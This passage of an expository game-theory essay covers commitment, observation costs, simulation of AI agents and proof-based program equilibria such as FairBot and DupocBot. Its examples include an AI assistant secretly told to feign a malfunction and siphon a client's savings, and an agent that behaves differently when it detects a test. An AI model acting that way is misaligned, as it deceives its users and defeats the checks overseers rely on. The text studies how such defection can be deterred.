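When the signal was 90% accurate, most leaders in Huck and Müller's experiment began as Bagwell predicted, but with experience they moved towards S. Followers mostly believed the signal. In the noisy games they answered a signal of S with C in only 16 of 212 cases, whereas Bagwell's pure equilibrium predicts that they always would. Leaders apparently learned that followers would respond to the signal, and took advantage of this. The final-round frequencies of S are consistent with van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium, but few followers saw a signal of C, so the equilibrium's prediction about how they respond to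 one remains nearly untested.

Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, reach a conclusion closer to Bagwell's. They take a game with the same payoffs as Conitzer's example of Up and Down and ask where large populations of leaders and followers end up if successful strategies spread. One of their models is the replicator dynamic, in which a strategy spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. With noise, the Cournot outcome is stable, and populations reach it from a sizeable set of starting points however small the noise is. Populations near the high-commitment equilibrium circle it without settling.

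A second class of models has finite populations in which players occasionally switch strategy at random. When such switches are rare, a population larger than one divided by the signal's error rate (more than 100 players at 99% accuracy) spends nearly all its time at the Cournot outcome. Once every leader plays the Cournot action and every follower ignores the signal, a single player who switches cannot lead the others to a different outcome. A leader who tries to commit gets no response, and a follower who heeds the signal loses a little whenever it is wrong. Among the dynamics examined, only continuous best response uniquely selects the Stackelberg outcome under small noise. It assumes that players adjusting their strategy know exactly what the other population is doing, which Oechssler and Schlag consider unrealistic. The later version, *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage*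 (Schlag and Oechssler, 2000), reports that almost all the dynamics allow the outcome without a first-mover advantage and often select it uniquely.

The students played at most ten rounds and were already in the habit of believing signals, whereas the evolutionary models describe where play ends up after a very long time, from many starting points. The experiment is probably the better guide when followers already act on what they see. The models suggest that once a population loses that habit, it may be very hard to restore.

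### Probabilities estimated from a sample

A leader can also commit to a mixed strategy. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004) prove in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* that if the follower knows the probabilities, the leader does at least as well as in any Nash or correlated equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In practice, though, the follower may have to estimate the probabilities from past actions. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, study a follower who sees *N* independent draws from the strategy and responds as if the observed frequencies were the true probabilities. This follower has no doubt that the leader is committed to some fixed mixed strategy, so again only legibility is in question.

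In their starkest example, the leader plays her first action with probability *p*. The follower's response gives her an expected payoff of *p* if he believes that *p* is at most 1/2, and −*p* if he believes that it is higher. With a perfectly informed follower, she should choose *p* = 1/2, which pays 1/2. But a follower who sees an odd number of draws will overestimate *p* exactly half the time. Her expected payoff is then ½ × ½ − ½ × ½ = 0. More draws don't help, because her commitment sits exactly on the line between the two responses, and even a tiny error can put the estimate on the wrong side. (With an even number of draws, an exact tie counts in her favour, so she keeps a little. With 100 draws, she gets about 0.04.)

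The leader can guard against this by committing to a *p* further below 1/2. If she commits to *p* = 0.4 and the follower sees 100 draws, his estimate will exceed 1/2 only about 1.7% of the time, and her expected payoff is about 0.39. With 10,000 draws, she can commit to 0.48 and expect a payoff very close to 0.48. Muthukumar and Sahai prove that the payoff from such commitments approaches the ideal as the number of observations grows. They also tested commitments in randomly generated security games, in which a defender guards one of five targets and an attacker chooses which to attack. The textbook commitment did badly on average, and the cautious version did much better even with many observations.

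Sampling can help the leader. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the follower's mistakes never hurt her. In one of Muthukumar and Sahai's examples, her payoff rises from 1/2 to 3/4 when the follower sees only one draw. They prove, however, that any gain from being misread shrinks as the follower sees more draws. A commitment to a single action avoids sampling error because every draw is the same.

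For a follower, the practical lesson is that the margin matters as much as the number of observations. A promise to cooperate with probability 0.95, when he needs only 0.8, can survive a rough estimate. If the promised probability is exactly what he needs, no finite sample can settle whether to rely on it. (How many runs a neural network requires is a separate matter.)

### Commitments only partly in view

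Some of what a leader does may stay hidden however long others watch. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) gives the example of a guard who can stand at one visible post or at either of two hidden ones. Over time, an attacker can learn how often the guard is at the visible post, but never how the guard divides the remaining time between the hidden ones, so the guard can build a reputation only for how often it is at the visible post. Moving from one hidden post to the other is an undetectable deviation, a change in an agent's behavior that does not affect anything others observe about it. A commitment is credible only if the leader cannot gain by such a change.

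Conitzer works through this game, with the leader choosing the row:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| b | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| c | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| d | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

The leader wants the follower to play A, but he will do so only if she plays b or d at least half the time. Without commitment, she plays a, which is always best for her, so he plays B and she gets 2. If he can see all her probabilities, she commits to playing a and b with probability 1/2 each. That leaves him indifferent, and if he breaks the tie in her favour by playing A, she gets 6.5.

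Now suppose he can't tell a from b, or c from d. A promise to play b is worthless, because a gives her more and looks the same to him. She must rely on d. But c gives her more than d when he plays A, so she will stick to d only if he plays B at least half the time. Her best option is to play a and d half the time each, while he plays A and B half the time each, which gives her an average of (7 + 2 + 4 + 1)/4 = 3.5.

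The same reasoning shows how much each further distinction would add:

| What the follower can tell apart | Leader's best payoff |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| a or b from c or d | 3.5 |
| The same, and also c from d | 5.5 |
| The same as in the second row, and also a from b | 6.5 |
| All four | 6.5 |

A follower must be able to tell the promised action from whatever the leader would be tempted to do instead. That is enough for the full value of commitment, and nobody gains if the follower can also tell other actions apart. For an artificial agent, a complete log of its payments may therefore be of little use if the temptation is to leak data.

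### Paying to run the agent first

So far the follower has seen the leader's move for free. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer describe a 2004 result by Felix Várdy for a follower who must pay to see it. The leader then loses the whole value of commitment in every pure equilibrium, however small the price. As in Bagwell's argument, a follower who already knows what the leader will do has no reason to pay, and a leader whom nobody checks goes back to her tempting action. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, find the same result in many standard models of competition.

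The value of commitment depends on what the follower can pay to observe. Morgan's *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* compares contests, where the follower can pay to see the leader's effort but not how effective it was, with tournaments, where he can pay to see its effectiveness but not the effort. Any cost of observation eliminates the value of commitment in contests, but tournaments preserve it fully if the cost is small enough. This is because the follower can infer the leader's effort from her incentives, but can learn a random outcome only by observing it. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds that if the follower can choose how precise the information he buys is, contests have a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

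For artificial agents, the natural way to look is simulation, which means running a copy of the agent before meeting it. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, illustrate it with a trust game. Alice has savings of $100,000 and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble to manage them. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which she and Bobble share equally. But Bobble may have instructed it to feign a malfunction and siphon off the whole $150,000. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

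| | Bobble's AI cooperates | Bobble's AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice trusts, Bobble earns more by defecting. She expects this and walks out, and both get nothing.

Bobble then shares enough of the AI's code for Alice to hire a programmer, at a cost of 7, to run it in a sandbox and find out which action it will take. If it will cooperate, she trusts it, and otherwise she walks out. Bobble cannot simply make the AI cooperate every time, because Alice would then save the 7 and trust it blindly, and Bobble would be tempted to defect. Instead, both sides randomise. If the AI defects with probability *d*, Alice's expected payoffs are:

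from simulating: 25(1 − *d*) − 7

from trusting blindly: 25(1 − *d*) − 100*d*

These are equal when 100*d* = 7, so *d* is 7%. Bobble gets 25 from cooperating whether or not Alice simulates. Defecting pays 150, but only if she trusts blindly. Cooperating and defecting are equally good for Bobble if she trusts blindly with probability 25/150 = 1/6, so she simulates 5/6 of the time. Alice's expected gain is 25 × 0.93 − 7 = 16.25, or $16,250, and Bobble's is $25,000. There is still about a 1.2% chance (0.07 × 1/6) that Alice trusts blindly when Bobble defects, and loses everything.

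As in Bagwell's game, looking is worthwhile only because breaches occasionally happen. They become rarer as simulation gets cheaper. If the cost in thousands is *c*, and *c* is below 20, the AI defects *c*% of the time and Alice gains 25 − 1.25*c*. At a cost of 1, the AI defects 1% of the time and she gains 23.75. She still simulates 5/6 of the time, because that frequency depends only on Bobble's payoffs.

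The original bad equilibrium also remains. If Alice expects the AI to defect at least 72% of the time, simulating returns at most 25 × 0.28 = 7, which is no more than it costs, so she does no better than by walking out. Sharing the code therefore makes trust possible but does not guarantee it. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove more generally that if a lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, cheap enough simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players.

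The model assumes that the AI cannot tell a simulation from the real interaction, or at least cannot react to the difference. It also assumes that the commitment is binding and that Alice learns the exact action, including the result of any randomising.

### When a run reveals only the probabilities

That last assumption is crucial. In their later work on unpredictable randomisation, Kovařík and colleagues let the agent use random numbers that the simulator cannot predict. Bob offers Alice a robot, and she can pay 2 to learn its mixed strategy. If she trusts the robot and it cooperates, both get 20. If it defects, she loses 100 and Bob gains 100. As before, both get 0 if she walks out.

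Suppose Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates. If Alice is going to simulate it, he can do better with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because she is unlikely to walk out over a 1% risk. He can lower the probability further. If the robot cooperates with probability *q*, trusting it is worth 20*q* − 100(1 − *q*) = 120*q* − 100 to Alice. To recover the 2 she spends on simulation, she needs *q* to be at least 102/120, or 85%. But she has already spent that money when she decides whether to trust, so she will accept anything down to 100/120, or 83.3%. Bob therefore chooses 83.3%, which would bring him 33.3 instead of 20 if she trusts the robot. Alice foresees that simulating would cost her 2 and gain her nothing, so she doesn't simulate. Without simulation, Bob's best robot always defects, so Alice walks out.

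She needs a commitment of her own to make it believable that she will reject any robot that cooperates less than 95% of the time, because trusting one that cooperates 90% of the time is still worth 8 to her.

Trust becomes possible again if Alice has a good intermediate option. Suppose she can also trust the robot partially, without the robot knowing. Partial trust gives her and Bob 10 each if the robot cooperates, but if it defects she loses 25 and Bob gains 25. Partial trust is then worth 35*q* − 25 to Alice, compared with 120*q* − 100 for full trust. Full trust is at least as good only if 85*q* ≥ 75, which means *q* must be at least 88.2%. If Bob sets *q* any lower, Alice switches to partial trust and his expected payoff falls from 29.4 to 11.8. He therefore sets *q* at 88.2%, where trusting the robot is worth 5.9 to Alice, more than the cost of looking.

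In equilibrium, Bob sometimes sends a robot that always defects, and Alice either simulates the robot she faces or partially trusts it without simulating. She is indifferent between the two when Bob sends the defecting robot with probability 2/25, or 8%, because her expected loss from partially trusting it then equals the cost of simulation. Bob is indifferent about sending it when she simulates about 31% of the time. The table compares the resulting payoffs with those in the basic game. The simulation cost is 2 in both.

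| What Alice can do | Alice's expected gain | Bob's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Trust or walk out, no simulation | 0 | 0 |
| Trust or walk out, simulation reveals the draw | 17.6 | 20 |
| Trust or walk out, simulation reveals the probabilities | 0 | 0 |
| Also trust partially, simulation reveals the probabilities | 3.4 | 17.2 |

Learning only the probabilities also fails in a wider class of games, those in which the simulated agent sees the other player's action before choosing its own. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in these games it never creates an equilibrium better for both players, assuming the agent never picks a response when another would be better for both. The agent can respond harshly to every action but one and offer the simulator just enough to choose that one, which leaves her no surplus to make simulating worthwhile.

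### When looking does harm

Being able to look is not always an advantage, even for the one who looks. In Bagwell's game, the follower gets 4 if he cannot see the leader's move and 2 if he can, because seeing it makes her commitment effective. The 2023 paper on simulation has a similar example, in which the simulated player chooses the column:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| D | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

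L is better for the column player whatever the row player does. Without simulation, the players choose D and L, and the row player gets 2. If the column player expects the row player to simulate, it prefers R, because the row player's best response is U, which gives the column player 2 instead of 1. The row player then gets only 1. Free simulation adds this second equilibrium to the first, but if the row player has to simulate, only the second remains, which is worse for the row player.

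In zero-sum games the harm falls on the simulated player, as it did on Bob when Alice knew his robot's draw in rock-paper-scissors.

Both players can also lose. Kovařík and colleagues describe two people who could start a business together and earn 100 each. One of them protects his share with a four-letter password. If the other guesses it, she ends up with 200 and he with −10, but a wrong guess lands her in jail, which counts as −999. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible passwords, so she doesn't try, and the business goes ahead. If she can easily simulate his choice, he knows she would steal the money, so he refuses to join and both lose the 100. Seeing only his probabilities would do no harm, because she still wouldn't know which password he had drawn at random.

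### The rule or the draw

A follower therefore needs the prediction grade of legibility for a one-sided commitment, and only for the input that will actually arrive. The commitment must also be binding. The follower needs a proof only if it must decide before knowing the input, and the proof must then cover every possible input.

If the agent randomises, a follower who knows the rule can respond correctly, so the commitment works for the leader. The follower may still gain nothing. Even if Alice could see the robot's probabilities for free, Bob would choose 83.3%, keep an expected 33.3 for himself, and leave her with nothing.

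Someone in Alice's position should therefore ask for the draw, by insisting on a deterministic agent or on receiving its random seed in advance. If the owner refuses, she should try to begin with a smaller stake, since that is what stopped Bob at 88.2%. But if the agent must also keep a secret from her, such as a password or a patrol route, seeing the draw could destroy the arrangement she wants to rely on, so she should ask only for the draws that decide whether the agent keeps its promise.

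## Conditional commitments by comparing, running and proving

When both cap owners must move at once, Bill's conditional promise has to depend on Rose's rule for choosing, and her rule may depend on his. If Rose's rule is to do whatever Bill does, and Bill's is to do the opposite of whatever Rose does, no pair of actions satisfies both rules. If each copies the other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the rules, and the rules don't determine which one happens.

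### Howard's levels and Danielson's programs

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nigel Howard was probably the first to study such conditional strategies systematically. He avoided the regress by arranging them in levels. On the lowest level, both players cooperate or defect. On the second level, Bill chooses among four rules for responding to Rose's action: always cooperate, always defect, copy her, or do the opposite. On the third level, Rose chooses a rule that assigns an action to each of Bill's four rules. A rule can refer only to choices on lower levels, so every combination has exactly one outcome.

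Cooperation becomes an equilibrium on the third level. Let Rose cooperate if Bill's rule is to copy her, and defect otherwise. Bill then faces these choices:

| Bill's rule | Rose's action | Bill's action | Bill's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Rose | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 |
| Always cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | −1 |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | 0 |
| Do the opposite | Defect | Cooperate | −1 |

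Copying is best for him, and Rose has no reason to change either, since she gets 2 by cooperating with a copier and 0 by defecting. But the two roles differ, and the theory doesn't determine which player should take which. It also doesn't explain why either player should expect the other to carry out an intention when ignoring it would give a higher payoff.

The philosopher Peter Danielson dropped the levels and treated an agent as a computer program, which may contain lines that let other programs read and run it. This deals with the doubt about intentions, because the program is both the rule and the thing that acts. But some pairs of programs loop forever without making a move. This happens when one program copies its opponent's move, the other does the opposite of its opponent's move, and each first works out what the other will do.

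Danielson built approximations of two conditional rules that reach a decision when they meet their own kind. One follows David Gauthier's idea of constrained maximization and cooperates if its partner would cooperate in return. The other, reciprocal cooperation, also requires that its partner would defect if it met defection. Against someone who always cooperates, the first gets 2 in the cap game and the second gets 3. Neither is guaranteed to reach a decision with every possible partner.

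### Program equilibrium and its folk theorems

In a program game, each player submits a program, which receives the text of the other programs as input and returns an action. If Rose submits *P* and Bill submits *Q*, then, leaving out random seeds:

Rose's action = run(*P*, *Q*)

Bill's action = run(*Q*, *P*)

A program equilibrium is a set of programs such that no player gains by submitting a different one. The definition assumes that players are bound by the programs they submit, because those programs are the ones that act.

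The old equilibria remain. If both players submit "always defect", neither gains by submitting anything else, and Duclaux and colleagues prove the same for any equilibrium in pure strategies. There are also new equilibria, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described in 2004 with a folk theorem. The name comes from the theory of repeated games, where, as *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007) notes, patient players can reach any feasible payoffs that are individually rational. Tennenholtz obtained a similar range of payoffs from a single round.

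Cooper and colleagues state his theorem as follows. Payoffs are feasible if some combination of independent mixed strategies produces them. They are individually rational if every player gets at least its minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. Payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if they are both feasible and individually rational. (Tennenholtz restricts the available programs to avoid trouble with programs that never stop.)

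Each player's minimax payoff in the cap game is 0, because the other can always keep his or her cap. Mutual cooperation gives both players more than that, so the theorem allows it. The theorem also allows a lopsided arrangement in which Rose always cooperates and Bill cooperates half the time, giving her 0.5 and him 2.5. If Bill's program defects against any program other than the expected one, Rose is better off accepting 0.5 than getting 0. The theorem therefore shows that programs can sustain cooperation, but it doesn't predict whether they will or on what terms.

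Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet prove a broader result for two players in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2007). Commitment is voluntary, so each player can still play the original game without it. Their equilibria also cover payoffs that require correlated actions. Suppose two people want to meet, and one prefers the park while the other prefers the café. Each gets 2 for meeting at their preferred place, 1 for meeting at the other and 0 if they miss each other. If one coin toss decides where both go, each gets 1.5 on average. They can't both get this average by randomizing independently, because they would sometimes miss each other.

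Conditional commitments can replace the shared coin. Each person picks 0 or 1 at random and writes it into a program. The programs then choose the park if the two digits match and the café if they differ. Neither person can change the odds as long as the other picks fairly. This method fits the setting of Kalai and co-authors, which Critch and colleagues describe as one where the designers may randomise but the programs may not.

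*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that such schemes require agents to reveal their commitment strategies or source code, which may be impractical, and that different implementations may be incompatible. How serious the incompatibility is depends on what a program does with the text it receives.

### Comparing text

The simplest conditional program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Tennenholtz used it, and later writers call it CliqueBot. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces the idea to R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate and their players get 2 each, but CliqueBot defects against any other program, so a player who submits one gets at most 0.

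CliqueBot needs only a copy of the other program, which it compares with its own code. It doesn't run or analyse the program, so it would work just as well on a file of a trillion weights that nobody understands. A match is enough because two copies of a deterministic program in the same position do the same thing.

Relying on exact text is also a weakness. Suppose Bill's programmer adds a comment, a note for human readers that the computer ignores. The two programs still follow the same rule, but their texts differ, so both defect. Cooper and colleagues imagine programmers in separate communities writing slightly different versions, with the same result. Removing comments before the comparison would fix the first case, but Rice's theorem rules out a general test of whether two programs behave alike.

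Deployed agents face a bigger problem than stray comments, because the text that has to match includes the system prompt, where an owner may keep a price limit or other private instructions. Two owners who want to rely on a comparison would have to give their agents identical instructions or move the differences into inputs that cannot affect whether the agents cooperate.

### Running the counterpart

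A program could instead run its opponent and copy what it does. Two such programs would never finish, since each would run the other, which would run the first again, and so on. In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Caspar Oesterheld solved this with a program called the ε-grounded FairBot, where ε is a small probability:

*With probability ε, cooperate at once. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and do what it does.*

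When two of these meet, each run stops with probability ε and otherwise starts another, so a chain contains 1/ε runs on average. With ε = 0.1 the average is 10, and the chance of more than 100 is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the action of the one it ran, so both players always cooperate even though each program randomises.

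To see when this deters defection, suppose Rose submits the FairBot and Bill's program cooperates with it with probability *q*. The FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*. Bill gains 3 when it cooperates and gives up 1 when his own program does, so his expected payoff is:

3[ε + (1 − ε)*q*] − *q* = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*q*

If ε is below 2/3, this rises with *q*, so Bill does best with *q* = 1, which gives him 2. If ε is above 2/3, he does best by always defecting. Oesterheld's payoffs are each 1 higher than those in the cap game, which leaves the bound unchanged.

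A smaller ε protects Rose better but takes longer to run:

| ε | Average runs in a chain between two FairBots | Bill's payoff if he always defects | Rose's payoff if he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.03 | −0.01 |

The FairBot uses the execution grade. It ignores how the other program is written, so changing a comment makes no difference, and Cooper and colleagues point out that it can handle programs that are hard to interpret. Like Alice's simulation of Bobble's AI, it works only if the other program acts the same way in a simulation as in the real game. A program game guarantees this because the input is the same in both, but a deployed agent might notice that it is being tested and act differently.

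### What simulation can and cannot sustain

With three players, each FairBot has two others to run. If it runs each of them with probability 1 − ε, every run starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. At ε = 0.1 that is 1.8, so after ten generations there are about 357 runs on average, and the number keeps growing. Cooper and colleagues call this a "hydra of simulations".

A program that runs only one of the other players' programs, chosen at random, keeps the number of runs down but may not be able to tell whom to punish. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can do nothing, or take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If everyone cooperates, each gets 6. A lone defector gets 11, and still gets 8 if player 1 takes 3 away. To deter player 2 from defecting,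 player 3 must therefore defect too, so that player 2 gets only 5 after player 1 takes 3. But if player 1 runs player 3's program and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell whether player 3 is cheating or punishing player 2.

Cooper and colleagues solve this with a sequence of random numbers that all the programs can read. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise, it runs all the programs, including itself, on the same sequence with some numbers removed from the start. Each simulated program has a lower count than the program running it, so the process must stop. These runs give the program a simulated history of earlier rounds, from which it can identify which program defected first.

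With the shared sequence, these programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than its minimax. Without it, each program has only private random numbers, and Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation then cannot sustain the full range of payoffs in Tennenholtz's result. Which equilibria remain possible is an open question, but Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem without shared randomness for games in which a player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The cap game is one of these, because Rose gains 3 if Bill hands over his cap, whatever she does, and loses 1 if she hands over hers, whatever he does.

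### Proving that the counterpart will cooperate

A third kind of program looks for a proof. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues published a FairBot that cooperates if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. With no limit on the length of proofs, this isn't really a program, since the search might never end. Critch and colleagues study a bounded version called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot:

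*Search every proof of up to k characters for one that the other program cooperates with this one. If the search succeeds, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

Nobody can exploit DupocBot if its proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. DupocBot cooperates only after finding a proof that the other program will also cooperate, so it never receives the payoff of −1.

When two DupocBots meet, both cooperate if *k* is large enough. This result is less obvious, because each program cooperates only if it first finds a proof that the other does. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, about 95% guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect.

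The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can prove *P* itself.

By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P*" can also prove *P*. A consistent system therefore can't prove this conditional for "DefectBot cooperates", where DefectBot is the program that always defects, even though the system's proofs are supposed to be correct. Let *C* be the statement that two DupocBots cooperate with each other. If *C* is provable, both programs find the proof and cooperate, so *C* is true. The system can prove this conditional directly from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove *C*.

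The proof of the theorem shows how the apparent circle closes. Leave aside the limit on length for a moment. A standard result in logic supplies a sentence, Ψ, that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then *C*". The argument then has four steps:

1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ is provable. Together with Ψ itself, this gives *C*. Any proof of Ψ therefore leads to a proof of *C*.
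2. A proof of *C* makes both programs cooperate, because of how they are written.
3. By steps 1 and 2, if Ψ is provable, then *C* is true. But this is exactly what Ψ states, so the reasoning so far is a proof of Ψ.
4. By step 1, this leads to a proof of *C*. Both programs find it and cooperate.

The students probably pictured an endless series of proofs, with a proof that the other program will find a proof that the first will find a proof, and so on. The sentence Ψ replaces this series with a single statement about itself, so the whole argument is finite. Once the length limit is restored, the proof must fit into *k* characters. It must mention *k*, but writing *k* takes only about as many symbols as it has digits, so a large *k* leaves plenty of room. Critch proved this bounded version of Löb's theorem in 2019, assuming that the proof system could check its own proofs efficiently. Duclaux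 and colleagues prove a weaker form of that assumption for a specific system and show that it is enough.

The theorem guarantees only that some sufficient *k* exists, so an owner can't use it to decide how large a search to allow. Trying every string in alphabetical order would also take time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues note that a program could try the known proof first and finish in a fraction of a second, although the details of that proof depend on how both programs are written.

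DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. It therefore treats a cooperative program as a defector when the program's code is too tangled for the search to find a proof. Cooper and colleagues raise this difficulty for large neural networks, where it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output.

### Small changes in the code

CupodBot, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", searches for a proof that the other program will defect. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. Two CupodBots with a large enough *k* both defect, even though CupodBot seems more generous than DupocBot because it never defects against a program that cooperates. The action that can become self-fulfilling is the one a program takes when it finds a proof. For CupodBot that action is defection, so the four steps above work equally well with "both defect"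 in place of *C*.

Even specialists can misjudge such programs. Critch and colleagues also describe DIMCID, which defects if it can prove the statement "if DIMCID cooperates, the other program defects". They write that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that it defects against every program when *k* is large. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects would also prove that statement. Finding such a proof would therefore make DIMCID defect, whatever the opponent does.

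Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they left the question open. The programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they take opposite actions, but the proof system might treat the two actions differently. Duclaux and colleagues settled the question in November 2026 by building a proof system that treats the actions alike. It represents cooperation and defection by the numbers 0 and 1 without specifying which is which, so swapping the two actions throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

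In this system, swapping the actions turns "CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot" into "DupocBot defects against CupodBot". DupocBot searches for a proof of the first statement and CupodBot for a proof of the second, so their searches succeed or fail together. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, which contradicts both proofs. Both searches must therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates by default. In the cap game, DupocBot's owner gets 3 and CupodBot's gets −1. This holds for every *k*, so CupodBot never finds a proof that DupocBot will defect, even though this is true and CupodBot has the full text.

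The Lean code that verifies these results is about 159,000 lines long, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it in about two months.

### When a search fails

It can be harder to prove that a search will fail than to carry it out. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program called AntiBot, which searches for a proof of up to *k* characters that it defects against a copy of itself. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So the search fails and AntiBot defects. If a proof of up to *k* characters showed that the search fails, it would also show that AntiBot defects, and AntiBot would find it, which is impossible. Any proof that the search fails must therefore be longer than *k* characters.

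This affects programs that people might want to use. DBot, for example, defects against any program that would cooperate with DefectBot, and cooperates with all others. DupocBot defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with DupocBot. But to cooperate in return, DupocBot must prove that DBot will cooperate, which means proving that its own proof search against DefectBot fails. If such a proof fits into *k* characters, both programs cooperate. If not, DupocBot defects and DBot gets −1.

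Nobody knows which of these happens. Duclaux and colleagues attribute this to an open problem about how long a proof their system needs to show that it contains no contradiction provable in *n* symbols. Logicians have shown that the length must be at least some fixed power of *n*, but not whether about *n* symbols are enough. The outcome of CupodBot against CIMCIC is unknown for the same reason. CIMCIC is a variant of DupocBot that only has to prove that if it cooperates, the other will too.

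An owner who wants an agent to be relied on by partners that search for proofs should therefore make it cooperate when it finds something specific, such as a proof or a valid signature. An agent that cooperates when it finds nothing wrong may be just as committed, but its partners may be unable to prove that it will cooperate.

### Programs of different kinds

An owner can't usually choose how the other side's program works, so it matters whether a program that runs its opponent can cooperate with one that looks for proofs. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that they can. When the ε-grounded FairBot meets DupocBot, suppose there is a proof that the FairBot cooperates. DupocBot will find it and cooperate. The FairBot then cooperates too, since it either cooperates at once or copies DupocBot. So if the FairBot's cooperation is provable, it is true, and Löb's theorem does the rest. (The note ignores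 limits on proof length.)

The table compares the three constructions against four simple opponents, assuming a large enough *k* for DupocBot.

| Program | The same program with a changed comment | The other robust type | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Both defect | Both defect, except when the FairBot cooperates at once | CliqueBot defects | Both defect |
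| ε-grounded FairBot | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | FairBot cooperates with probability ε |
| DupocBot | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both defect |

(For CliqueBot, "the other robust type" means either of the other two programs.)

Oesterheld proves that CIMCIC belongs to the same compatible group. PrudentBot belongs to it too. Before cooperating, PrudentBot also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, so it takes advantage of unconditional cooperators. Because the FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, PrudentBot has to accept opponents that cooperate with DefectBot that often. It is less certain that PrudentBot belongs to the group when proofs have a length limit. Duclaux and colleagues construct a bounded PrudentBot, but whether it cooperates with DupocBot, or even with itself, depends on the same open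 problem about proof length.

Duclaux and colleagues also examined which of eight programs would spread in a population, using the payoffs of the cap game. The programs included DupocBot, CupodBot, DBot, DefectBot and one that always cooperates. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but under the replicator dynamic, every population they started from a random mix ended in full cooperation. Under the other possible answer to the open problem, 95.9% did. In most populations, DupocBot survived alongside programs that are easier to exploit. The result assumes that programs read each other's full text without error. The question of translucency arises when programs see only a signal about each other.

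### Conditions on sharing private information

The programs described so far are given each other's payoffs. In many negotiations, each side has private information that it may be reluctant to reveal. Suppose a seller can show that an item cost her 40, and a buyer values it at 80. If she reveals her cost first, he can offer 41. If she hides it and demands 90, he refuses, and they lose a trade worth 40 in total.

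*Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) studies commitments that make disclosure conditional. The seller's program could be written to reveal her cost only if the buyer's program will reveal his valuation and set the price halfway between the two. The price is then 60, and each gains 20. The paper proves a folk theorem for such commitments and gives conditions under which agents can reach efficient outcomes without a third-party mediator. It also identifies cases where conditional disclosure achieves full cooperation but unconditional disclosure doesn't.

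They also implement the idea in programs. The result is an approximate equilibrium, in which no player expects to gain more than a small amount by submitting a different program, given its beliefs about what the others know.

To rely on such an arrangement, the seller has to know how the buyer's program will use her cost before she reveals it, not only that the program will cooperate. If her program can run his in isolation, it can test his on her actual cost and discard the result if the price is unfair. Otherwise, she needs a proof that covers every cost she might reveal.

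### Language models that write and read programs

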